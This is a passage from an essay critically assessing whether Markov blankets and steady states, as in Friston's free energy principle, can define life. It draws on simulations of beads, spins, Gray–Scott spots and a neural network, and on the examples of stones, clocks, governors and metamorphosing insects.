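In their replies, the theory's supporters concede most of the mathematics. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that an absence of direct influence does not in general produce a blanket. They work out when it does for systems with a bell-shaped steady-state density, including some with nonlinear dynamics. In the linear case, with the form of flow that Friston now recommends, the blanket fails only if some sensory state has both solenoidal coupling to an external state and a direct statistical link to an internal one. They argue that such sensory states should become rare in large systems where all interactions are local. Each state then has links to only a few others, so the few sensory states coupled to a given external state seldom include one linked to a given internal state.

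This argument about size is reasonable, and it applies far better to cells than to systems of four variables. But it assumes that statistical links, like physical ones, are local, which is part of what a blanket is supposed to explain. The two lists are also not random draws. A sensory state in a thin membrane is close to both sides, so the lists are most likely to overlap there. If locality does produce blankets, they will probably be thick. Heins and Da Costa leave it to future work to check whether realistic models meet their conditions.

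Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that the average flow differs from the change in the average. They trace the confusion to an unfortunate choice of notation in a 2020 paper and say that the free energy principle never depended on the two being equal. Two flows can share a resting point without taking the same route to it, or even without both reaching it. For example, one flow can head straight for the origin while another, made by turning every arrow of the first by 90 degrees, circles it forever. In their view, the principle does not settle whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described as doing so.

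That answers the objection that the theory is wrong, but it makes the theory somewhat less useful. If a system can share a minimum with an inference process while moving quite differently, then we can know that the theory applies to a cell without knowing what the cell will do next.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, also considers the criticisms largely correct but not fatal, and recommends moving from states to paths. This deals with the leak described above, which came from the blanket's unknown past, because the path-based blanket includes the boundary's entire history. But no one could observe that entire history by looking at the surface at a given moment. Sakthivadivel says that the principle is not very informative about the linear examples "because linear systems are not interesting", and expects it to be more informative about nonlinear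 and chaotic systems.

### Chaos and magnets

The argument can't safely rely on chaotic systems. At equilibrium, a lack of direct interaction between inside and outside produces a blanket because, as with the undriven beads, no part of the energy involves both sides at once. In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) tested whether anything similar holds for two nonlinear systems away from equilibrium. Conor Heins, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote the reply about sparse coupling.

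They measured conditional mutual information, which is how much, on average, someone who already knows the state of the blanket would learn about the outside from the state of the inside. Unlike a correlation, it detects relationships of any shape. It is zero if there is a blanket and positive otherwise.

The first test used two Lorenz systems of three variables each, joined through one variable in each system. Friston, Heins and three co-authors had earlier reported a blanket in this pair, but they had approximated its probabilities with a bell-shaped distribution and claimed a blanket only for the approximation. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues instead estimated the probabilities from ten million simulated trajectories. Conditional mutual information was close to zero in an uncoupled pair, as expected, but clearly positive in the coupled pair, so the reported blanket was a product of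 the approximation.

The second test used a network of six spins. Each spin points up or down and tends to align with or against the others that influence it. Physicists developed such models to study magnets and now also use them for networks of neurons. With six spins, the probabilities can be calculated exactly. When the influences were symmetric, the network settled at equilibrium and had a blanket. When they were asymmetric, the network produced entropy and the blanket leaked. The leak tended to grow with entropy production and was especially noticeable near the transition between order and disorder.

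This is awkward for a theory of life, because organisms are far from equilibrium. In a commentary, *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, Aguilera and Buckley (2022) conclude that blankets must be "highly unusual" in living systems. Results from networks of six spins can't support so broad a conclusion. Systems can keep their blankets away from equilibrium, as the driven beads did, although the beads broke Friston's rules about influence. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues say that larger systems might behave differently, but that either view is speculation for now.

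### Spots that divide

*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, October 2026) reports a larger test, which used a simulated chemical mixture in which spots grow, stretch and split in two. The Gray–Scott model contains a substrate, U, which is continually fed in, and an activator, V, which decays. Two molecules of V can convert one of U into a third V. Pearson showed in 1993 that these rules, together with diffusion, are enough for spots to reproduce. When crowded, the spots compete for substrate, and some die. Even if the spots aren't alive, they are much more like organisms than beads or spins are.

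Friston said a candle flame has no Markov blanket because its pattern changes too fast. The spots meet this condition better, since a typical spot moves about 3 per cent of its radius in the time the background chemistry takes to settle. Pearson outlined each spot on a grid of about a million points and compared the average concentration of V in its core with the average in a ring just outside it. He chose the net flow, or flux, of each chemical across the outline as the blanket.

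Across 96,315 observations of spots, the mutual information between core and ring was 0.075 nats. Once the flux was known, it should have dropped to about zero, but it rose to 0.130. The increase appeared in all 20 random subsamples, and a different method of outlining the spots gave a similar result. A simpler, linear analysis looked more favourable because the flux removed about 38 to 40 per cent of the shared variance, but it missed the nonlinear part of the dependence.

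The rise occurs because flux is a collider, meaning a joint effect of two causes. If Ann and Bob are strangers, knowing Ann's height doesn't help you guess Bob's. But if you know that Ann is 10 centimetres taller than Bob, you can work out his height from hers. Similarly, a diffusive flux depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides of a boundary, so once you know the flux, learning the concentration on one side helps you infer the other. A dial doesn't have this effect, because it passes on information about the air without also depending on the gardener.

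Pearson then replaced the flux with the concentrations at the boundary, which are themselves states of the system. Knowing them lowered the dependence by 19 per cent, to 0.061 nats. This supports the collider explanation, but most of the dependence remained. He kept flux as his main test because trying variables until one worked would have invited the objection from Raja and colleagues that a blanket can be imposed on almost anything after the fact.

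One kind of blanket did work, a band of the mixture surrounding the spot. Pearson summarised the band's concentrations and measured how much information the spot's core still carried about a ring beyond the band, given that summary. As a control, he did the same for discs of equal size where there was no spot.

| Dependence (nats) | No band, flux only | Band of 8 grid points | Band of 16 | Band of 24 |
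|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Empty discs | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The negative values are noise in the estimates. A band of 24 points, slightly more than the radius of a typical spot, screens the core almost completely. Friston's supporters could fairly say that short-range interactions have produced a blanket, as he predicted, and that it is thick, as the argument from locality suggests.

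But the empty discs also have blankets, and theirs are thinner. Pearson concludes that the screening occurs in any field in which chemicals diffuse, and that only the extra eight points of dependence are due to the spots. The working blanket also lies entirely in the medium around the spot. If a cell had a blanket like this, it would be largely water that nobody would count as part of the cell. So this kind of blanket doesn't distinguish an organism from a patch of its surroundings or show where the organism ends.

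Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, using a simple statistical model of his own. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards, a pattern the theory would seem to predict. It was also almost the same as the improbability of the spot's flux, and it closely followed a much cruder measure, how far a spot's shape departs from the average shape. A theorist can therefore calculate a sensible free energy for a system whose proposed blanket has failed, so a curve that looks right is not evidence of inference.

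The study has limits, which Pearson acknowledges. It covers one model with one setting of its parameters, and it tests only a few of a vast number of candidate blankets. The equations contain no noise, whereas Friston's theory assumes it. Pearson looked at single moments, so the results do not directly test the version of the theory that uses whole histories. His measures of inside and outside are crude averages, but averaging cannot create information, so a fuller description of the two sides would show at least as much dependence between them, and the flux would still fail as a blanket. A fuller description of the boundary might do better. The spots also have no membrane. A real cell's membrane blocks most molecules and admits others through specific channels, so a cell might be better screened than a patch of activator.

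### How leaky can a blanket be?

Defenders of the argument can require only that the boundary approximately screen off the inside from the outside. Sakthivadivel has written of "weak" Markov blankets in large, sparsely coupled systems, and Pearson considers whether his spots would meet a condition of this kind. He thinks they would with the thick band as the boundary, since less than 0.01 nats of dependence remains, but not with flux and boundary concentration, because so much of the dependence remains.

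Relaxing the requirement that the blanket exactly screen off the inside from the outside has little effect on the mathematics of free energy, which is still an upper bound on surprisal. It is a bigger problem for interpreting the inside in terms of beliefs. If the inside has another source of information about the outside, a belief calculated from the blanket alone leaves out some of the information the inside carries.

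A definition of life would also need a limit on leakage, and it is hard to see what would determine that limit. An absolute limit, such as 0.01 nats, would admit any two things that barely interact, because they have little dependence to begin with. The weakly coupled linear system above would pass easily, even though a third of its correlation gets through. A limit on the proportion that gets through is stricter, but the empty discs would still pass. Individuality may be a matter of degree, as biologists already accept for lichens and colonies. Leakage would then be useful to measure, but it would not supply a line between the living and the nonliving.

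### Blankets in models and blankets in nature

All these tests began with somebody choosing variables. Friston chose eight internal subsystems, and Pearson outlined the spots before looking for their blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues think the theory's literature confuses two kinds of blanket at this step. They name the first a Pearl blanket, after Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the concept. It is the smallest set of variables in a probability model that, once known, makes one variable independent of all the others, and statisticians use it to simplify calculations. A Friston blanket is meant to be a boundary in the world, such as a cell membrane, through which an organism senses and acts. Bruineberg and colleagues accept Pearl blankets but deny that Friston blankets follow from the same mathematics. Friston blankets need extra assumptions about what organisms are, and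 Bruineberg and colleagues think the philosophical conclusions depend mostly on those assumptions.

Their best example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. The patient's brain can also make the same neurons fire. If we treat the brain's command as the internal state and the spinal neurons as an active state, the standard rule for finding blankets puts the doctor's hammer in the patient's blanket, because the hammer is another cause of something the internal state influences. This is statistically correct. The spinal neurons are a collider, so if they have fired without a hammer tap, the brain probably sent a command. But it is an absurd account of where the patient ends. Moving the neurons inside the patient doesn't help, because the kick then becomes the active state, and anyone who pushes the leg becomes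 part of the blanket.

Blankets also change with the model's level of detail. In the knee-jerk reflex, the hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. A model that included these steps would have a different blanket from one that left them out. Scientists choose the level of detail partly to suit their data. Someone with brain scans that average over many thousands of neurons cannot model the firing of single ones. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that nobody can simply detect a blanket and use it to establish where a system's boundary lies.

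They are right about that, but once someone has specified the variables and how to measure them, whether one set screens off another is a question of fact. The flux around Pearson's spots could have passed this test, and it failed. The statistics don't determine which variables to use, however. This matters for a definition of life because the blanket was supposed to identify the organism, and in practice people have had to identify the organism, or something standing in for it, before they could look for its blanket.

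*A Matter of Time* (2026) accepts this and claims less for blankets. It replaces the single blanket around an organism with many overlapping ones, each associated with a process that helps to keep the organism going. These blankets need not all be real, and the pattern of couplings alone is not enough to identify them. A blanket counts as a meaningful boundary only if it matches an interface that matters to how the organism maintains itself. The proposal therefore uses self-maintenance to select boundaries, whereas Friston tried to derive self-maintenance from the boundary.

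## Are a steady state and a boundary enough for life?

Even if every cell has an adequate Markov blanket, perhaps a thick or slightly leaky one, a definition of life would also need everything with a blanket and a steady state to be alive.

### From living things to all things

Friston ended his 2013 proof by attributing four properties to biological systems. They are ergodic, meaning that the long-run average of any measurement of them converges. They have a Markov blanket. They exhibit active inference, meaning that their internal states appear to represent the hidden causes of their sensory states, while their active states help cause those sensory states. And they are autopoietic, by which he means that their active states appear to keep their structure from dispersing.

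Friston derives two of his four attributes, active inference and autopoiesis, from the other two, ergodicity and a Markov blanket. If his lemma holds, any ergodic system with a Markov blanket therefore has all four. He brings in life only when he says that he will "associate this behaviour with the self-organization of living organisms".

He saw this difficulty himself. He writes that there are probably uncountably many Markov blankets in the universe and that each involves active inference, so he asks whether lifelike behaviour is everywhere.

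Later work is about things in general. Friston and colleagues begin their path-based account by asking what properties something must have if it exists, in the sense of having characteristic states or dynamics. They call any such thing a "particle", whatever its size, and say that their approach "dissolves the bright lines between physics, biology and psychology". Ramstead, Friston and colleagues say that the principle covers human beings, the patterns that some chemical mixtures form, and "utterly simple, inert structures at equilibrium, like stones".

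### Stones, clocks and steam engines

The pebble that van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) discuss in *Between pebbles and organisms* shows how a stone qualifies. Its surface molecules can be the sensory states, because water and neighbouring stones press on them and warm or cool them. The layer just beneath can be the active states, since it affects the outside through the surface. The rest of the pebble is internal. If these two layers screen the middle from the river, a theorist may describe the middle as inferring the river's temperature.

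Being out of equilibrium distinguishes an organism from a stone at equilibrium, but not from every lifeless system. Van Es and Kirchhoff agree that a pebble needs no exchange with its surroundings to remain a pebble, but they add that plenty of lifeless systems have nonequilibrium steady states. Even a stone can be in one, by the ordinary definition. If it lies on warm ground in cold air, heat flows through it steadily while the temperature at each depth stays the same. This stone differs from a cell because it would still be a stone if the heat stopped. A definition could require that the flow sustain the system's pattern, but a bath with the tap running and the convection rolls in a heated liquid both meet that requirement.

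In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) apply the theory to two pendulum clocks hanging from one movable beam, an arrangement Christiaan Huygens studied in the seventeenth century. Each pendulum shakes the beam slightly as it swings, which nudges the other until the two clocks keep time together. They treat the beam as the blanket, and say that the pendulums actively infer each other because the motion of one then carries information about the motion of the other.

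Their choice of blanket is doubtful. Huygens's clocks settled into swinging in opposite directions, so their pushes on the beam nearly cancelled. Seeing one pendulum at the left end of its swing tells you that the other is at the right, even if you already know the state of the almost motionless beam. The beam responds to both clocks, like the middle bead of three, and doesn't screen them off from each other. But this does little to keep clocks out of the class of living things. Replacing the beam with two lighter ones joined by a spring gives each clock its own beam, as in a row of four beads. The path-based version of the blanket then exists, though the clocks are no more alive than before.

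A Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens again. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, derived the engine's behaviour from free energy. They wrote down a model in which the arm angle ψ (psi) is a noisy reading of a hidden state, and the hidden state tends to return to a set angle ψ₀. If μ is the estimate of the hidden state and μ′ is its estimated rate of change, then

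F = ½[π₁(ψ − μ)² + π₂(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))²] + a constant

Here π₁ and π₂ are the precisions (inverse variances) that the model assigns to the reading and to the hidden state's motion, and α is the rate of return. Baltieri and colleagues assume that α is very large, which pins μ at ψ₀. Apart from the constant, that leaves only ½π₁(ψ − ψ₀)². An agent that acts to reduce this quantity changes its action, a, at the rate

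da/dt = −c(ψ − ψ₀)

With a suitable choice of the constant c, this is the standard equation for changes in the engine's speed near its resting point.

By this stage very little inference is left, because free energy is just the squared distance of the arms from their usual angle, and the "belief" stays at ψ₀ whatever the arms do. The theorists chose the constants to match the engine. If the water level replaces the arm angle, the same steps let one say that the bath predicts its own level and drains until the level matches the prediction.

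Baltieri and colleagues conclude that virtually any system can be described this way. They say the model belongs to the observer, so looking for it inside the governor would be a category mistake. They also note that the engine could equally be treated as the agent, with the governor as its environment. Their result shows that a successful free energy description is no evidence of life. It isn't a direct counterexample to the 2013 lemma, because they did not test whether the governor has a blanket, and the noise in their model represents an observer's uncertainty.

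### Low entropy and constant motion

Friston's first attempt to narrow the class uses the entropy of the blanket, which measures how widely the blanket's states vary. One system can have many blankets. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of its cells. Friston conjectures that the blanket with the least entropy characterises a biological system, and that its entropy might measure how lifelike the system appears. This is somewhat plausible, because a boundary has to stay fairly constant while the things on either side of it change.

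Entropy is a physical quantity in the sense that we can calculate it from measurements, but for continuous states its value depends on the units. The middle of the three beads has an entropy of 1.42 nats. Measuring its position in units a tenth as long adds 2.30 nats, although the bead hasn't changed. Comparing blankets with different numbers of variables is even harder, because each extra variable raises or lowers the entropy by an amount that depends on that variable's units.

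Even with the units fixed, the measure gives the wrong ranking. Making the springs four times as stiff halves the spread of the beads and lowers the entropy of the blanket by 0.69 nats. By this measure, stiffening a lifeless mechanism makes it more lifelike, and a stone is more lifelike than either version.

Friston acknowledges that minimum entropy isn't enough to characterize life, because biological systems act on their environment, "unlike a petrified stone with low entropy". He suggests that organisms keep moving among a limited number of states and revisiting them. This may depend on solenoidal flow, the circulating part of the motion, which he thinks "may hold the key for characterizing life forms".

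Circulation is a better physical condition, since it doesn't depend on the choice of units, and cells and sleeping people both satisfy it. It excludes the undriven beads but admits the driven ones, along with a cup of coffee that someone keeps stirring, and it may also admit stones. A full description of a stone includes the speeds of its atoms, whereas the beads sit in syrup so thick that only their positions matter. A vibrating atom cycles through positions and speeds, and this counts as solenoidal flow even at equilibrium. A theorist could require circulation that produces entropy, which would exclude a stone at an even temperature, but the stone on warm ground would still qualify, as would the steam engine and the clocks, which run on falling weights.

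### Particles that act

Living things may differ from stones because they act. In 2019, Friston distinguished active from inert particles using information length, a physical quantity that varies by degree and has no natural threshold for life. Van Es and Kirchhoff explain that it is high if a system's internal states vary a great deal and low if they are largely static. A shingle beach has a higher value than a single pebble, because its many different pebbles respond differently to waves and weather. Van Es and Kirchhoff also imagine lifeless systems complex enough to match a bacterium's information length.

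The path-based account distinguishes more sharply between active particles, which have at least one active state, and inert particles, which have none. Friston and colleagues say that this rules out panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere, because nobody could observe whether an inert particle was minimising free energy. Their example is the interior of a black hole. This argument is about what observers can find out, and it excludes very few objects, because an object's interior almost always makes some difference to what is outside it. A pebble gives off heat, diverts water and shifts its neighbours, so van Es and Kirchhoff count it as having active states. Any object also pushes back when something pushes it.

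Friston and colleagues draw two further distinctions. Random fluctuations are negligible in a conservative particle, as they are in most large objects, but not in a dissipative one. A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active states influence its internal states only by way of its sensory states, so that it appears to infer its own actions. Friston and colleagues propose strange particles as a description of sentient behaviour, and not as a definition of life. Still, if life were the most sophisticated kind of particle in their scheme, one would expect organisms to be near the top:

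| | Active | Conservative | Strange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | No | No |

The thermostat qualifies as strange because its heater affects its controller only by warming the room, which changes its sensor's reading. A bacterium, by contrast, is small enough for molecular noise to matter, and the filaments that Friston treats as its active states lie inside it and act directly on its contents. Someone who chose different variables for the bacterium might classify it differently. The conditions for being strange are physical, because they concern noise and patterns of influence, but if they were used as a test for life, the thermostat would pass more easily than the bacterium.

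### Choosing among futures

Kirchhoff and colleagues make the most promising proposal. They accept that pendulum clocks perform active inference, but call it "mere" active inference. Organisms perform "adaptive" active inference, which requires a model with temporal depth, meaning that it covers the likely consequences of different actions. An adaptive system selects the action with the lowest expected free energy, which is roughly the action most likely to resolve uncertainty and lead to the kinds of sensation the system usually has.

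Kirchhoff and colleagues give the example of a land animal that has to stay away from a river's edge without first falling in to find out what happens. They say an adaptive pendulum could jump from beam to beam, looking for one whose tiny movements showed that another pendulum was present.

Unlike the others, this proposal reflects the fact that organisms often prepare for conditions that haven't arrived yet, whereas clocks and stones don't. But it is hard to say in physical terms when a system has a model of the future. An animal that keeps away from rivers may be comparing possible outcomes, or it may have a reflex that turns it away from the sound of water. Kirchhoff and colleagues themselves describe how such avoidance could evolve. Animals that enter the water drown, and after a few generations the survivors' descendants keep their distance. No animal needs to compare futures for this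 to happen, although a theorist could still describe each one as if it did.

A test for having such a model would help. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes *being* a model from *having* one. An outside observer can treat a Watt governor as a model of its environment, whereas a brain may have a model that it uses to make inferences. Scientists are entitled to say that a system has a model if that hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions. An experimenter might, for instance, look for states inside an animal that change with what is about to happen while its present surroundings stay the same. This standard is sensible, but it is meant for nervous systems, and the abilities it might help explain include imagination and voluntary action. If life required having a model in this sense, trees would probably not count as alive.

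Adaptive inference doesn't sort the other cases reliably either. A thermostat that uses weather forecasts to compare heating schedules chooses among futures, but hardly anyone would call it alive. A swimming bacterium compares the concentration of food now with the concentration a few seconds ago. It needs a short memory for this, but it can steer by the comparison without evaluating alternative courses of action. A person in dreamless sleep doesn't evaluate any for hours at a time, so the condition would have to require only the ability to do so.

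The sea squirt is also a difficult case. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that it "eats its own brain" once it has attached itself to a suitable spot. They use it to illustrate a surprising consequence of their view, that adaptive inference aims at a world so predictable that mere inference is enough. If adaptive inference were what made something alive, a sea squirt would become less alive as it reached such a world. An adult sea squirt still regulates its internal chemistry, which seems a much better reason to call it alive than any foresight it has left.

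Strictly speaking, Kirchhoff and colleagues offer adaptive inference as an account of autonomy, which they think living systems have and pendulums lack. Kirchhoff later moved away from this account, arguing with van Es that autonomous systems are defined by a network of processes that keep one another going, and that adjusting their exchanges with the environment is only a contingent feature.

### A network that regrows

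Whether these conditions are sufficient for life affects whether some artificial systems count as alive. McCulloch (2025), in *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition*, describes a simulated neural network that is said to maintain a nonequilibrium steady state by minimising variational free energy. In most of the experiments, the network predicts a changing signal, compares its predictions with the correct values, and uses the errors to adjust its connections. It also keeps a slowly changing record of which groups of connections would do most to reduce the error, and uses this record to prune some groups and grow others.

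The network recovers from some kinds of disturbance. After McCulloch removed 75 per cent of its structure, it regrew until its error was within 4.7 times the original level. In another test, training on an unrelated task raised its error on the first task by 8,745 per cent, but a single learning step restored performance to within 1.4 per cent of its earlier level.

McCulloch writes that living systems differ from inert matter in their capacity to resist the slide towards maximum entropy. If this network has that capacity, and the capacity is enough for life, then the network is alive. But minimising free energy probably does not keep the network in existence. Its "free energy" is the error on its task, which McCulloch interprets as an approximation to variational free energy. McCulloch calls surprise an existential threat, yet in one experiment, without a step that rescales the updates,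 the network's error stayed at its starting level for all 100 steps. The network learned nothing and predicted badly, but it still existed, whereas a cell that completely failed to regulate its salt would soon die.

Simulations raise a more general difficulty, because blankets and steady-state densities are statistical, and a simulation can share the statistics of whatever it simulates. Driven beads simulated on a laptop have the same steady-state density and the same calculated entropy production as real ones in syrup. The heat the laptop gives off depends on its processor, not on this calculated value. If the statistics were sufficient for life, a good enough simulation of a cell would be alive, and so would any part of Friston's simulated soup that met his criteria.

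Some people will accept that conclusion. Those who don't can also require that a real flow of energy sustain the states in question. McCulloch's network would fail this requirement, because the computer would store its connections just as safely if the error were a thousand times larger. But a system can have a blanket and a steady state without meeting this additional requirement about what keeps it going.

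### Is the principle trivial?

Raja and colleagues attribute this breadth to what they call the "Markov blanket trick". If a theorist can draw a blanket around almost anything, and the free energy description follows from the blanket, then it is unsurprising that the description fits almost everything. The philosopher Colin Klein makes the related objection that the free energy principle is a tautology. Some supporters accept the word, including McCulloch, who says that the principle "follows from tautology", because systems that failed to minimise free energy would have lost their boundaries and would no longer exist to be observed.

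Any system with a suitable blanket and synchronisation map can be described as minimising free energy. This is a theorem, so its lack of exceptions is not a flaw. The claim that a particular cell has a suitable blanket is a separate, factual one and can be false, as it was for the flux around Pearson's simulated spots. The charge of triviality is fair only if a theorist responds to such a failure by trying other boundaries until one works.

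Ramstead and colleagues reply that the principle was always meant as a piece of mathematics, not an empirical theory. They distinguish dynamics, which describe how something behaves, from mechanics, which explain that behaviour with equations of motion. Theorists use the principle to derive and interpret the mechanics. It has no empirical content of its own, so experiments can't confirm or refute it, although they can count against a particular model built with it. Ramstead and colleagues can even accept the word "trick", in the complimentary sense of a useful modelling device. They grant that the principle is vacuously true of all sorts of particles, which they attribute to its generality, and they call it "something of a boon" that the principle implies nothing specific to cognition.

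Replying this way means giving up the claim that a steady state and a boundary are enough for life, as Ramstead and colleagues say plainly. They think the principle can't be used to determine where life begins, and that their framework doesn't allow conclusive distinctions between living and non-living systems. Friston is a co-author, so he has endorsed the view that the conditions of his 2013 lemma do not define life.

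Ramstead and colleagues also argue that nobody should want a principled line between living and non-living things. They say it would mean that organisms and stones did not share the same physics, and so would imply a sort of *élan vital*, the special life force some earlier thinkers believed in. That doesn't follow, because physicists can distinguish ice from liquid water by how the molecules are arranged, even though both obey the same laws. A line between cells and stones could likewise depend on how their parts are organised, without any new force.

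A biologist could still use the free energy principle as a language for defining life, by specifying the kind of model that fits only organisms. Kirchhoff and colleagues attempted something like this with temporal depth. But then the specification, rather than the principle, would distinguish life from other things, and it might be easier to state in other terms. The online essay *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* makes this complaint about a thermostat, which can be described as predicting a constant temperature and using the heater to make the prediction come true, but is easier to think of as a feedback control system. The essay adds that the principle applies equally well to bacteria and humans, so it is an odd place to start on questions that probably have different answers for each.

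## Must a living thing be in a steady state?

A definition of life based on a steady state and a boundary can also wrongly exclude living things. Children grow, caterpillars become butterflies and every animal eventually dies, so it isn't obvious that an organism ever settles into an unchanging distribution over its states.

### Ergodicity

Friston's 2013 argument assumes that living systems are ergodic. A system is ergodic if the fraction of time one copy spends in each state, over a long enough period, matches the fraction of a large number of copies that are in that state at a single moment. The three beads in syrup are ergodic, so a very long film of one row would show the same distribution of positions as a photograph of a million rows.

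Friston needs this assumption to connect how a system behaves over time with its entropy, or how widely its states are spread. For an ergodic system,

H = ∫ p(x) I(x) dx = lim (1/T) ∫ I(x(t)) dt, as T grows without limit

The first integral is the average surprisal over the steady-state density p, which is by definition the entropy H. The second is the average surprisal of a single system over a period T. If the two are equal, a system that keeps its surprisal low from moment to moment also keeps its entropy low, and Friston thinks this is how organisms resist dispersing.

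But no organism lives forever. An animal with a 1 per cent chance of dying each year has about a 37 per cent chance of being alive after a century and about a 0.004 per cent chance after a thousand years, and the chance approaches zero as more time passes. Taken literally, then, the steady-state density of a mortal creature describes its remains, and a creature that drifts towards the states that are probable under that density is drifting towards death.

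Growth and ageing keep an animal from reaching a steady state, even if we count only the states it occupies while alive. A person at eighty, for example, is not in the same states as at eight. If animals died at random but never aged, the proportions of survivors that were hungry or fed, or asleep or awake, could settle to fixed values even as their numbers dwindled. Mathematicians call these fixed proportions among survivors a quasi-stationary distribution.

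Even when long-run averages exist, a system may take too long to reach them. A small sample of dilute hydrogen can take far longer than the age of the universe to return close to an earlier arrangement, and a cell has vastly more possible arrangements. There are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins 200 amino acids long, and no cell could ever make more than a tiny fraction of them.

Supporters of the theory answer that organisms need only be "locally ergodic", meaning that they keep revisiting a limited set of states. Breathing, eating and sleeping fit this description well. However, the equation above requires a distribution that settles, and revisiting some states doesn't guarantee one. Some of Friston's later papers don't mention ergodicity and assume "weakly mixing" dynamics instead, but this assumption is no weaker, because every weakly mixing system is ergodic.

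### A caterpillar's likely states

Suppose an insect spends 20 days as a caterpillar, 10 as a pupa and 20 as a butterfly, and then dies. If a biologist treats the share of time the insect spends in each condition as its probability, the surprisal of each condition depends on how long the record is:

| Length of record | Caterpillar | Pupa | Butterfly | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 0 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
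| 50 days | 0.92 | 1.61 | 0.92 | Infinite |
| 365 days | 2.90 | 3.60 | 2.90 | 0.15 |

The same insect has different likely states in each of the three records. If it stayed in the states that are likely in the first record, it would never grow wings. It is as likely to be a butterfly as a caterpillar in the second, and it is most likely to be dead in the third.

None of these distributions is a steady-state density, because the insect is certain to be a caterpillar on day 10 and a butterfly on day 40. Any steady-state density a system has must give zero probability to states that the system leaves and never returns to, so the insect's surprise would be infinite for as long as it is a caterpillar.

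A lineage of butterflies fits the theory better. Its members grow from egg to butterfly and then lay more eggs, so over many generations the share of time spent in each stage could stay constant. But the steady state would then belong to the lineage, and the definition of life was supposed to apply to individual insects.

Whether a living thing appears to be in a steady state depends as much on the variables recorded as on the length of the record. Metamorphosis drastically changes an insect's shape but may hardly affect the salt concentration in its cells. Its DNA sequence stays nearly constant from egg to butterfly, but also for some time after death. A good variable would stay steady through metamorphosis and change at death, but to find one, a biologist has to know already which insects are alive.

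### Stability of what?

The phrase "steady state" can also conflate two kinds of stability. Homeostasis keeps a quantity such as temperature within limits, while robustness preserves a system's structure and abilities through disturbances. Friston once imagined a snowflake with wings, which could fly to colder air to avoid melting. This example obscures the difference, because a snowflake that flew into a sauna would lose both its temperature and its shape. An animal, however, can survive a departure from its normal temperature, and a fever may even help it survive an infection.

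Cancer also raises the question of which system has to be stable. In some models of gene networks, a cancer cell is in an attractor, a pattern of gene activity to which the cell tends to return, so the cell may be stable while the patient is dying. Supporters of the free energy principle have cited such models as evidence that living systems have steady states, but the models show only that certain cells have stable patterns of gene activity. Some of these networks also have many attractors that match no known cell type, so finding an attractor in a model doesn't show that an organism uses it.

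Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) object to an assumption behind all of this, that a theorist can list an organism's possible states in advance. Three numbers are always enough to describe the positions of three beads, but before wings evolved, nobody could have listed wing angle among the variables of animal life. They propose instead that living systems balance a tendency to vary against a tendency towards uniformity, and that losing some of their organisation lets them reorganise in ways nobody could have specified beforehand. The objection is much stronger for evolution than for metamorphosis, because an entomologist who knows the species can include wing angle among the variables before the caterpillar has wings.

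A defender can reasonably say that all models idealise, but a useful idealisation has consequences that scientists can check. The spin models that physicists use for magnets leave out nearly everything about real atoms, yet they explain how many simple parts can switch together from disorder to order. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's simplified equations for nerve impulses fit recordings from the giant nerve fibre of a squid. For a steady state to be a useful idealisation of organisms in general, someone would have to derive a measurable prediction from it, and the general principle doesn't supply one. Neuroscientists do use variational free energy as a statistical tool for choosing between models of brain scans, but this doesn't show that brains minimise free energy.

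### Flames, membranes and machines

In 2013 Friston denied that a candle flame has a Markov blanket, because its matter is in constant flux. But the matter of the cell membrane, his standard example of a blanket, is also in constant flux. Cells continually take in patches of membrane and add new ones. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its entire membrane in an estimated 4 to 10 minutes, and this turnover helps it to move. Many of the enzymes inside a cell are also much shorter-lived than the cell. In this respect a cell is more like a flame than a pendulum, which keeps the same rod and weight as it swings.

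Material turnover is central to the philosopher Nave's case against the free energy principle, made in *Every body's gotta eat* (2022) and developed in a book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025). If a blanket consists of particular molecules, the slime mould's blanket is gone within minutes while the slime mould carries on, so its existence can't depend on preserving that blanket. If the blanket consists of roles, such as serving as the membrane, it can last as molecules are replaced, but someone must again identify the organism's organisation before finding its blanket. A supporter of the principle could instead treat the fixed blanket as a useful fiction. That is fine in a model of how an animal regulates its temperature, but a theory of life in general can't leave out turnover if turnover is part of what makes organisms different.

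Nave illustrates the difference with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. This partly automated system monitors millions of sensors and matches supply to demand to keep the grid at 400 kilovolts. It also runs on electricity, so if it failed at this task for long enough, its backup generators would run down and it would stop. To that extent it depends on its own success, as an organism does. But its transistors and copper wires would survive the blackout, and it could start again when the power returned. A bacterium, by contrast, depends on its own activity to keep its parts in existence, because its membrane and enzymes fall apart unless its metabolism keeps repairing and replacing them.

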